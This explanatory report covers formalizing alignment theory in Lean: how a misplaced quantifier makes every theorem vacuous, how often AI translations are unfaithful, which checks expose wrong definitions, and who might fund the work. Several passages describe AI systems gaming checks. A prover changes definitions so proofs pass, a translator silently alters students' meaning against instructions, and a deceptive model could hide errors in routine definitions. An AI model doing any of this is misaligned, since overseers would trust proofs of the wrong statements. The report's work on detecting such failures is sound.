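
Lean has other conventions of this kind. For natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0, and any number divided by zero is 0. These conventions save mathematicians many small proofs, but in decision theory they could change what an agent does. Suppose a program plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against its twin and is certain it will defect. A Lean file defines the best action as the one with the highest expected payoff, given that the program takes it. Because cooperating has probability zero, its expected payoff is undefined on paper, but in Lean the formula divides 0 by 0 and gives 0. Defecting is worth 1 point, so it is the best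 action. Subtracting 4 points from every outcome shouldn't change the choice, but defecting is then worth −3 and cooperating is still worth 0, so cooperating becomes the best action.

If one AI system writes the definitions, the statement and the proof, the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the statement under those definitions. Miranda considers a valid proof of the wrong statement worse than no proof. So someone who understands the theory has to write or check the definitions.

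### One misplaced quantifier

In logical induction, a trader exploits a market if its plausible net worth has a lower limit but no upper limit. The lower limit has to be a single number that holds on all days:

```
∃ b : ℝ, ∀ n, ∀ W ∈ plausibleWorlds (D n), b ≤ netWorth W P T n
```

Suppose the author of the file writes this instead:

```
∀ n, ∃ b : ℝ, ∀ W ∈ plausibleWorlds (D n), b ≤ netWorth W P T n
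```

Now each day only needs its own limit on the trader's losses. Every trader meets this condition, because by day n it has traded a finite number of shares and can't have lost more than $1 on each, so its possible losses up to that day are finite. They can still grow forever, because the limit can be larger the next day. "Exploits the market" then just means that the trader's possible gains have no upper limit.

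Take a sentence φ that the deductive process never settles. Gödel's incompleteness theorem guarantees that Peano arithmetic has such sentences. One trader buys a share of φ every day and another sells a share every day. If the price on day i is pᵢ, the buyer's best case is that φ is true, and it then gains 1 − pᵢ that day. The seller's best case is that φ is false, and it then gains pᵢ. After n days, their best cases add up to

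(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ) + p₁ + … + pₙ = n.

With a constant price of 90 cents, for example, after 100 days the buyer could be $10 ahead and the seller $90. Whatever the prices are, the total of their possible gains grows forever, so at least one of the two traders has unlimited possible gains. That trader is also very easy to compute, so it exploits the market, and no market meets the criterion.

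Any statement about all logical inductors is now true, because nothing satisfies the definition. Lean would accept a proof that their prices always converge and also a proof that they never do. An AI prover could prove every such theorem in the original paper within minutes, and the project would appear very successful.

Mathlib's `BddBelow` has the quantifiers in the right order, so an author who used it would avoid this mistake. But most definitions specific to alignment theory have no ready-made version in Mathlib.

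### How often machine translations are wrong

Several groups have measured how often AI systems write Lean that compiles but has the wrong meaning. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) used 227 statements from four university textbooks, and counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two AI judges from different companies both graded it at least 9 out of 10. *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used harder problems and tested the translations in Lean itself. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) covered only statements that already had complete Lean proofs.

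| Study | Material | Compiled | Faithful | Human checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, agent using GPT-5.2 | 227 textbook statements | 87.2% | 57.7% | Three people reviewed every translation that compiled but failed |
| Han and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 with Lean tools | 178 postgraduate and research problems | 61.8% | 11.2% | Mathematicians approved the tests |
| *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge* | 314 proved statements | 100% | About 43% | One person read 45 of them |

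The three human reviewers in the textbook study did not know the judges' grades. A majority of them agreed that 54 of the 67 rejected translations were wrong, which is nearly a quarter of all the statements. One of these translations had a condition for every loop in a region, but the condition never used the loop, so it was always true, like the condition with the misplaced quantifier. Another was about sets of matrices that contain the inverse of each of their members. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix met every condition and made the statement false.

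Lean's error messages caused some of the mistranslations. When Zhang and colleagues let the agent see them, the share of translations that compiled rose by 49 percentage points, but 22 of those points were translations that the judges rejected. A model can remove an error by changing what the statement means. The judges accepted 83% of the translations that took one or two steps but only 12% of those that took 19 to 24.

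*LeanSide* (2026) describes a similar problem with a system that translates students' proofs. Experts found that it had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases the system corrected a student's small mistake, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, so that the Lean would compile. It did this despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning even when the student was wrong. A theorist would want to know about such a mistake, and a silent correction in the Lean could leave it in the paper.

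The low score on research problems is mostly real too. Two mathematicians read the translations that compiled in six setups with other models and judged an average of only 18% faithful. Length seems to matter a lot. On ProofNet, an older set of short undergraduate problems, nearly every translation that compiled was also faithful. Han and colleagues' statements are about 1.6 times as long, and their reference solutions need an average of 4.5 supporting definitions and lemmas, while ProofNet's need none. Alignment theory is much more like the research problems in this respect.

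These figures come from models that are no longer the best. Zhang and colleagues also tried GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, whose translations compiled for 94% and 96% of the textbook statements without tools. The older GPT-5.2, acting as judge, rejected 54 of their translations. Newer models reviewed these rejections and attributed only four to errors in the translations, and the other 50 to errors by the judge, defects in the textbook statements, or both. But Claude Opus 5.5 did part of this review, including of its own translations, and nobody reviewed the accepted translations. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have trained on them. Translation errors on textbook material have probably become rare, but these results are weak evidence about obscure theories.

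Reported results from human audits also vary widely. In *M2F* (2026), an expert compared machine-written statements with the textbooks and papers they came from and found nothing to correct.

### Tests that could expose a wrong definition

Sanity-check lemmas can catch the misplaced quantifier, but only if someone chooses the right ones. An obvious lemma is that a trader who keeps buying φ at 40 cents and selling it at 60 exploits the market, but this is true under both definitions. A more useful lemma is that a trader who buys φ at 50 cents every day does *not* exploit the market if the process never settles φ. This is false with the misplaced quantifier, so no prover could prove it. Authors tend to think first of examples that a definition should include, but here they also needed one it should exclude.

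Han and colleagues use a stricter version of the same idea. For each theorem, they prepare a set of consequences, which they call shadows, that together imply it. A translation passes if it implies every shadow and the shadows together imply it, so it can't be too weak or too strong. With AI help, preparing the checks takes about ten minutes per problem. But the method requires a correct Lean version of the theorem to start with, so it is better for grading many translations of a known statement than for writing the first definition in a new theory.

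Requiring a proof that the defined object exists would also expose the misplaced quantifier. The main theorem is that every deductive process has a logical inductor. A prover could refute the faulty version with a process that never outputs anything, because that leaves φ unsettled forever. The choice of example matters here too, because every market passes if the process contradicts itself. Li's faulty utility axioms would also pass a simple existence test, because an agent indifferent between all lotteries satisfies them.

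Existence proofs don't catch definitions that are too easy to satisfy. Suppose the file said that a trader exploits the market only if its net worth never falls below zero. A trader that buys φ at 40 cents is immediately 40 cents down in the worlds where φ is false, so it would no longer count as exploiting the market. Logical inductors would still exist, but some could let a price swing between 40 and 60 cents forever. The lemma about buying at 40 and selling at 60 would expose this error, although it doesn't catch the misplaced quantifier.

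Two people or models could also write the definition separately and ask a prover to show that the two versions are equivalent. If only one had the misplaced quantifier, the prover could find a trader that exploits a market under one version and not under the other. Zhang and colleagues used equivalence proofs to check one of their judges, GPT-5.2. It had graded the two translations differently in each of nine pairs that Lean proved equivalent. A failed search doesn't settle whether two versions are equivalent. In another of their tests, limited searches proved 113 of 183 pairs equivalent and left the rest undecided.

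The main weakness of double formalization is that both authors may misread the source in the same way. If the informal text says that "on every day, the trader's possible losses are bounded", both could easily put the quantifiers in the wrong order. Using two models doesn't remove this risk, because different language models tend to make the same mistakes.

Provers can expose an error in a formal statement without anyone planning a test. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes how the AI system Aristotle solved a Lean version of Erdős problem 124. That version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. Someone who gets a three-line Lean proof of a result that takes pages in the original paper should reread the definitions before relying on the proof.

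### Helping people read the definitions

Lean Compass, a tool by Yanahama and Sannai, lists the definitions a reviewer needs to read. It starts from a theorem and follows everything its statement depends on, including what the definitions themselves depend on. It leaves out lemmas used only in the proof, because the kernel has checked those, and it treats Mathlib's definitions as correct.

This can save a lot of reading. One theorem about Brownian motion depended on 227 items in its project, and Compass reduced the list to 14. On average, it removed between 94% and 99% of the items in three projects that consist mostly of proofs, but only 27% in a cryptography project that consists mostly of definitions. For logical induction, Compass could leave out the long construction of the market, but a reviewer would still have to read the definitions of worlds, orders, net worth and efficient computation.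 The faulty condition would be on the list, but the reviewer would still have to notice that two symbols were in the wrong order.

Many theorists can't read Lean comfortably. On the platform run by Chen and colleagues, an AI agent translates each important Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original, and a person compares the two. The person who starts a project has to confirm each statement separately, so none can be accepted unread by accident.

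A checked theorem has to be compared with the original source. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* examined a machine-written library in which 1,834 of 1,864 items came only with a description by the system that had written the Lean. Comparing that description with the Lean mostly tests whether the system's outputs are consistent with each other. Even with the right source, a tired reader could easily take "each day there is a bound" and "there is a bound for all days" to mean the same thing.

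### Keeping a prover from changing the question

The mathematician behind the Manifund proposal has seen Claude Code change definitions. A prover that did this could prove every theorem about all logical inductors at once by moving one quantifier in a definition.

Lean's *Comparator* prevents this if the definitions are in the challenge file. According to its documentation, it compares every definition that the statement uses, so a solver can't quietly change what "exploits" means. It also rejects proofs that use axioms outside a permitted list. However, it doesn't check that the challenge file itself is correct. If the misplaced quantifier was there from the start, Comparator would reject any solution that fixed it.

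Comparator offers less protection when the challenge leaves a definition blank. Suppose the challenge has a blank for whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and requires a proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to whatever fills the blank. A solver can fill it with the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. According to the documentation, someone or something else must always check such solutions. This limitation affects the problems where theorists most need ideas, such as the MAIS problem of finding a new quantity to describe plateaus in learning.

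An audit of axioms can reveal unproved assumptions in a proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues flagged 199 uses of axioms or missing proofs in ProverBench, a set of 325 problems for testing provers. If a problem file declares something as an axiom, a solver can cite it without proving it. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes a tool that compares a Lean project with its source paper item by item. The tool checks proofs only for `sorry`, so it would count a proof that relies on such an axiom as complete.

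Lean's `#print axioms` command would list the extra axiom. Duclaux and colleagues' files rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, and FormalSLT's rules require this too. But the command would not catch the misplaced quantifier or Li's mistake. People have also found and repaired faults in the checking software itself.

### Who should write the definitions

One reason the Manifund proposer gives for writing definitions and statements by hand is that Lean protects against a dishonest prover only if the prover doesn't also choose the statement to be proved. According to Jana and colleagues, mathematicians supplied the target statements for Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement of that theorem fits on one line and thousands of people could check it, but the definitions behind a statement in alignment theory can be long.

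People also make mistakes in Lean. When Han and colleagues tested their method on ProofNet, whose statements people originally wrote by hand, they excluded 31% of the problems because the Lean versions had known faults. Some of these faults may date from the conversion to Lean 4, but the figure is still far higher than the few errors found for the newest models on textbook statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also describe a mistake in another benchmark that can be checked by hand. The file included the assumption that no number smaller than N was a period of a certain sequence, but under its definition 0 always counted as a period. The assumptions contradicted each other, so any conclusion followed.

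Very few people know both Lean and a theory such as infra-Bayesianism. A theorist who writes the definitions alone is likely to make beginner's mistakes in Lean, such as with division by zero or subtraction, while a Lean expert working alone may misunderstand the theory. Current models are better at Lean than most theorists and have been trained on more of the theory than most Lean experts have read, so it seems sensible to have them draft the long, routine definitions.

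The theorist should still write the few definitions that most of the meaning depends on. In logical induction, these are the definitions of exploitation and of a logical inductor, which take less than a page. Before seeing any machine-written Lean, the theorist should also list examples that the definitions must include or exclude, such as the bag of colored balls for infra-Bayesianism. The list can be in ordinary prose, and a model can turn it into lemmas. Two models could draft the routine definitions independently, and a prover could try to prove the two drafts equivalent, prove the lemmas and show that a nontrivial example exists. Once the definitions pass these checks, they should go into a challenge file that the prover can't edit.

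This division of labor assumes that the drafting model's errors are accidental. The Manifund proposer describes current systems as only a little adversarial when they formalize definitions, but wants people to practice writing definitions before more capable systems arrive. A deceptive model could hide an error in a routine definition, and every later proof would still pass. The proposer wants to test how well people can spot deliberately wrong formalizations, with and without AI help. If even experts usually miss them, writing much more by hand would make sense, despite the extra mistakes.

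## Who would pay for the work

Writing definitions by hand takes someone months. The only direct request for funding to formalize alignment theory in Lean appears to be a 2026 proposal on Manifund. The mathematician who posted it would work alone, so most of the budget is salary.

| Monthly item | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Salary, including taxes | $3,000 | $4,000 |
| AI subscriptions and computing | $200 | $500 |
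| Contingency | $300 | $500, including conferences and meeting researchers |
| Total per month | $3,500 | $5,000 |
| Length | Two months | Six months |
| Total | $7,000 | $30,000 |

Free computing would save this project between $400 and $3,000. Neither version includes money for the bounties the mathematician would like to pay for machine-checked solutions.

In late July the project had no bids on Manifund. By early August Manifund listed a $15,000 offer as pending, but it isn't clear whether the payment went through. At the larger version's monthly rate, $15,000 would pay for three months of work.

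The offer came from grantmaking.ai, which gives out $1 million from the donor Anton Makiievskyi. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* lists grants of $5,000 to $50,000 for projects that reduce existential risks from AI. *We're building grantmaking.ai* explains that big funders take months to decide and can't serve requests this small. The fund has paid $17,800 to "Formally verified autoresearch for theoretical mech interp" (the study of what neural networks compute internally), so its reviewers seem open to formal methods. Recipients must post public updates every quarter, which should show what the Lean project produces if it goes ahead.

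### Money for the theories themselves

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel work together as the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, or CORAL. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked donors on Manifund to pay for a third researcher for about a year, but the appeal raised nothing. CORAL had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. The money came from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a donor lottery, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

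The larger Lean budget would fund CORAL for about four weeks. The different outcomes on Manifund don't show that donors prefer Lean to theory, because the amounts requested were so different. At CORAL's rate of spending, a third researcher could cost up to $200,000 a year, four times grantmaking.ai's maximum grant.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks a panel of evaluators where the donor Jaan Tallinn should give money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended grants, including these for theorists:

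| Recipient | Recommended in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Sam Eisenstat's research program | $593,000 |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 |
| James Payor | $202,000 |
| CORAL | $140,000 |

These four grants total about $1.2 million, or 3.5% of the round. All are for general support, so the recipients could hire someone who knows Lean without asking the funder. Five percent of CORAL's grant, or $7,000, would have paid for the smaller version of the Manifund project. Theorists seem to have preferred to spend the money on theory, which makes sense if they think the field is short of concepts.

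ARIA appears to be a closer match because it already funds both alignment theorists and people who know formal methods. Its *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists 15 seed grants with budgets of up to £500,000, but doesn't give individual amounts. One grant supports Kosoy's research agenda, and another supports Dovetail Research, which works on agent foundations. Others are for checking software and hardware, including a large benchmark for software verification by the company Galois. None of the 15 projects is obviously about putting alignment theory into a proof assistant. One is called "Formalising and Mitigating the 'Eliciting Latent Knowledge' Problem", but formalizing a problem can just mean stating it mathematically.

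ARIA still invites applications for these grants. A joint project between a theorist and a verification specialist would fit the subject well and would combine the two kinds of knowledge needed to write a faithful definition.

ARIA's much larger Safeguarded AI program is less suitable. *Safeguarded AI* describes an open-source toolkit that AI agents will use to model and verify critical systems. ARIA had also planned to fund a new organization to build specialized AI for this work, but it canceled the plan because it expected ordinary progress at AI companies to reach the same goals. Anyone who asks ARIA to pay for formalization should expect the same argument for waiting, and should probably request money to choose and review definitions rather than to write proofs.

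The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), would have been another good source of funding, but it has closed to applications. It started in July 2025 with over £15 million and had reached £27 million when UK AISI announced the first 60 grants. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which lists among the topics computational complexity, which logical induction depends on, and game theory, which proof-based cooperation depends on. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says a similar program is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

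### Resolution's $160 million

Resolution has by far the most money for alignment theory. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, granted it a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after its first conversation with Resolution. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* calls it the funder's largest AI safety grant.

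The base includes a "small regranting budget" for alignment research outside Resolution and for shared infrastructure that its researchers depend on. Resolution hasn't announced the size of this budget or set any of the $160 million aside for formal work.

A Lean library of alignment definitions would count as shared infrastructure if Resolution's researchers depended on it. They currently plan to do informal mathematics, so an applicant would do better to present the library as outside research. The cost would hardly matter because the larger Manifund budget is less than 0.03% of the base.

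Resolution could also do the work itself. Its staff include people who know Lean and logical induction, and it expects to spend heavily on AI models. In its launch post, Resolution said it hopes to share its automation tools with related organizations where possible. It may have more reason to formalize the theory if its models produce more informal proofs than people can check.

Small grants sometimes lead to large ones. In August 2023, four grantmakers with budgets from Manifund gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, which later merged into Resolution. Manifund is raising money for more of these budgets and features its best results, so this example is weak evidence about the average small grant. But someone who wants to formalize a theory has to convince only one of these grantmakers. Thirteen of them gave away $2 million in 2025.

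Manifund also reports that people generally expect employees of Anthropic and OpenAI to give a lot of money to AI safety soon, and expect there won't be enough good projects to spend it on. If they're right, it may be easier to find $30,000 than another person who knows both Lean and agent foundations.

### Funders of formal mathematics

The nonprofit Lean FRO (for "focused research organization") develops Lean. It started in July 2023 with a five-year mission to make Lean self-sustaining. Its first funders were Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Richard Merkin (Lean FRO, 2023). The Sloan Foundation had learned that ordinary academic structures and incentives are poorly suited to this kind of work. Making software faster and easier to use takes years and produces few publishable discoveries.

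Alex Gerko, who founded the trading firm XTX Markets, later gave $10 million. Half went to Lean FRO and half to Mathlib, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*. Mathlib's half is for covering more mathematics and adding definitions useful for programming. It could reasonably pay for a general theory of polynomial time, which logical induction needs and many computer scientists want. It is much less likely to pay for definitions of traders or infradistributions, which hardly anyone outside alignment would use.

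Renaissance Philanthropy also runs the AI for Math Fund, with XTX Markets as its founding donor. The first call offered $9.2 million, with applications due January 10, 2025, according to a notice from the proof assistant project Mizar. The fund eventually gave $18 million to 29 of 280 applicants, according to Georgia Tech's *Anton Leykin Awarded AI for Math Fund Grant*. The average grant was about $620,000, roughly twenty times the larger Manifund budget.

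The fund pays for open-source tools, data for training AI, and easier access to advanced systems. When it opened, Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, hoped it would choose tools that people would actually use over "research notes about tools that aren't usable in practice". Two of its grants give an idea of what it likes:

- EPFL's *Advancing Mathematics with AI* (2025) describes a project to build open-source tools that translate whole research papers into Lean.
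- MIT News' *AI for Math grants accelerate mathematical discovery* describes a project to connect Mathlib to a large database of objects from number theory. Andrew Sutherland, one of its leaders, calls the development of theorem provers "under-resourced".

Alignment theorists could use the translation tools for free. They could also offer their little-known theories as test material, though they would have to find time to judge the translations.

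Governments could pay much more. *The Infinity Project*, from the US think tank IFP, proposes that the US government spend $112.5 million over five years to formalize all of mathematics. Mathematics institutes would compete for the money, and experts would begin by formalizing statements by hand. DARPA, the US defense research agency, already has a smaller program, expMath, on AI and abstraction in mathematics. Abstraction here includes finding useful concepts, which agent foundations needs most, so a theorist could suggest alignment problems as a test for such a program.

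IFP argues that companies won't pay to formalize mathematics, partly because mathematics has no direct commercial value. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem and OpenAI's Lean proofs count against this prediction. But those projects also advertised the companies' models, and a well-organized library of definitions from agent foundations would make a poor advertisement.

Companies that build provers have a second reason to pay, which is to sell verified software. Logos Research is building a Lean library to help AI models write provably correct code, according to Imperial College London's *Logos Research plans to make AI reasoning trustworthy in high-stakes environments*. Such a company has little commercial use for a theorem about logical inductors. But Axiom Math used its prover on Aumann's agreement theorem, so companies will sometimes take on a problem because it makes an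 interesting demonstration. The nine open matches between programs would be good candidates.

In Tau Ceti, by contrast, contributors pay for the AI that writes their code. The project pays for the first reviews, though it has almost no budget, and the organizers hope that large contributors will later cover this cost for everyone. Anyone can use the results under an open license, but a theorist who writes a roadmap for polynomial time still has to pay for an AI subscription or interest someone who has one. The organizers worry that AI costs will keep some researchers out and don't yet know what to do about it.

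### Few papers, and benefits for everyone else

In *Embracing AI and Formalization*, Alper writes that most career mathematicians are overwhelmed with academic duties and keep their few spare hours for research. He asks where they would find time to learn Lean. Alignment theorists have the same problem, and many also depend on short grants, so they need new results to show the next funder.

Mayer wrote a paper about a Lean project, as did Duclaux and colleagues, but both papers reported new theorems. A file of only definitions and known results would be harder to publish. Reviewing someone else's file is even less rewarding, although the file may not be worth using without an expert's review.

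Shared libraries also have a free-rider problem. Suppose a library of decision theory would cost $20,000 to write and would save each of five research groups $6,000. It is worth writing because it would save $30,000 in total. But a group that paid for it alone would lose $14,000, while a group that waited for another to pay would gain $6,000. All five groups will therefore wait unless they can agree to split the cost.

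A funder can solve this by paying the $20,000. An organization that employs four of the five groups could also pay, because it would save $24,000. Resolution seems to be becoming such an organization, since it has hired several of the people who would use a library for agent foundations. But those hires may not want a library yet, because they joined to create new theory.

Good proofs are much easier for funders to pay for than good definitions. A funder can use Comparator to decide who has earned a bounty for a proof, but nothing similar exists for a new definition of an agent. Because proofs are easy to count, funders could well spend their money on them even though they are already cheap.

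A funder could hold back part of a grant until a different group uses the definitions to prove something new. This would be a demanding test, since no group seems to have done it yet. A researcher with little money might also be unable to wait for the payment. Paying a second theorist to review the definitions would be simpler. At the Manifund project's higher salary, a week of review would cost about $1,000.

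### Whether formal problems help to train stronger AI

Some people who worry about AI would object to funding this work. Every formal statement could be used as an exercise to train a prover, and *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* notes that checkable proofs make Lean very attractive for reinforcement learning. If training AI to prove theorems also makes it better at general reasoning, a library meant to help alignment could bring dangerous AI closer.

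Some funding proposals treat training data as a benefit. The Infinity Project would train AI on matching pairs of ordinary and formal mathematics. In the Manifund proposal *Stipend to produce human formal proof training data for mathematical AI safety*, a master's student in Bonn asked for living costs while running a program to train 15 to 20 graduate mathematicians in Lean. The program would produce at least 30 to 50 formalized results for AI systems to learn from. The student argued that more accurate mathematical AI would make fewer costly errors in finance and infrastructure. That concern is separate from whether a very capable system would pursue the wrong goals, a problem that better training data could make worse. The request had no bids in March 2026.

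Jeremy Gillen had a related worry about joining Resolution, which was that its work on automating alignment research might improve AI capabilities and so leave less time to solve alignment. Gillen's best guess is that Resolution will only try to make the best use of existing capabilities, and will avoid automation research that might improve general-purpose ones. By that standard, using an existing prover on logical induction is fairly harmless, but training a new one on alignment problems would be harder to defend.

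The main reply to the objection is that alignment theory would add very little to the material AI companies already have. A question bank of 1,000 statements would be less than 0.4% of the number of theorems in Mathlib in March 2026, and Tau Ceti is even larger than Mathlib. Companies can also have models translate open conjectures or invent new problems.

Counting statements may understate the effect, because a strong model can learn more from a hard problem than from a routine lemma. But a model learns from the kernel's checks only if some of its attempts succeed, so it learns nothing from questions that no prover can answer. Ordinary mathematics has plenty of questions that are just within reach. The reply therefore seems right for a library of definitions and open questions, at least while the library stays small.

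The theorems could matter more than the training data. Kosoy hopes that one line of CORAL's research will explain why deep learning works so well or lead to competitive new learning algorithms. Another would formalize recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself more capable. Results like these could help people build stronger AI whether or not anyone writes them in Lean, and a good prover might find them sooner.

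Resolution plans to publish openly by default, after checking whether a result could be misused. Theorists could check their questions in the same way before giving them to a prover. A question about whether two programs cooperate is unlikely to speed up AI development, while a request for a much faster learning algorithm might. Keeping all the Lean files private would be safer still, but it would prevent other groups from building on the definitions and so remove the main reason to fund them.
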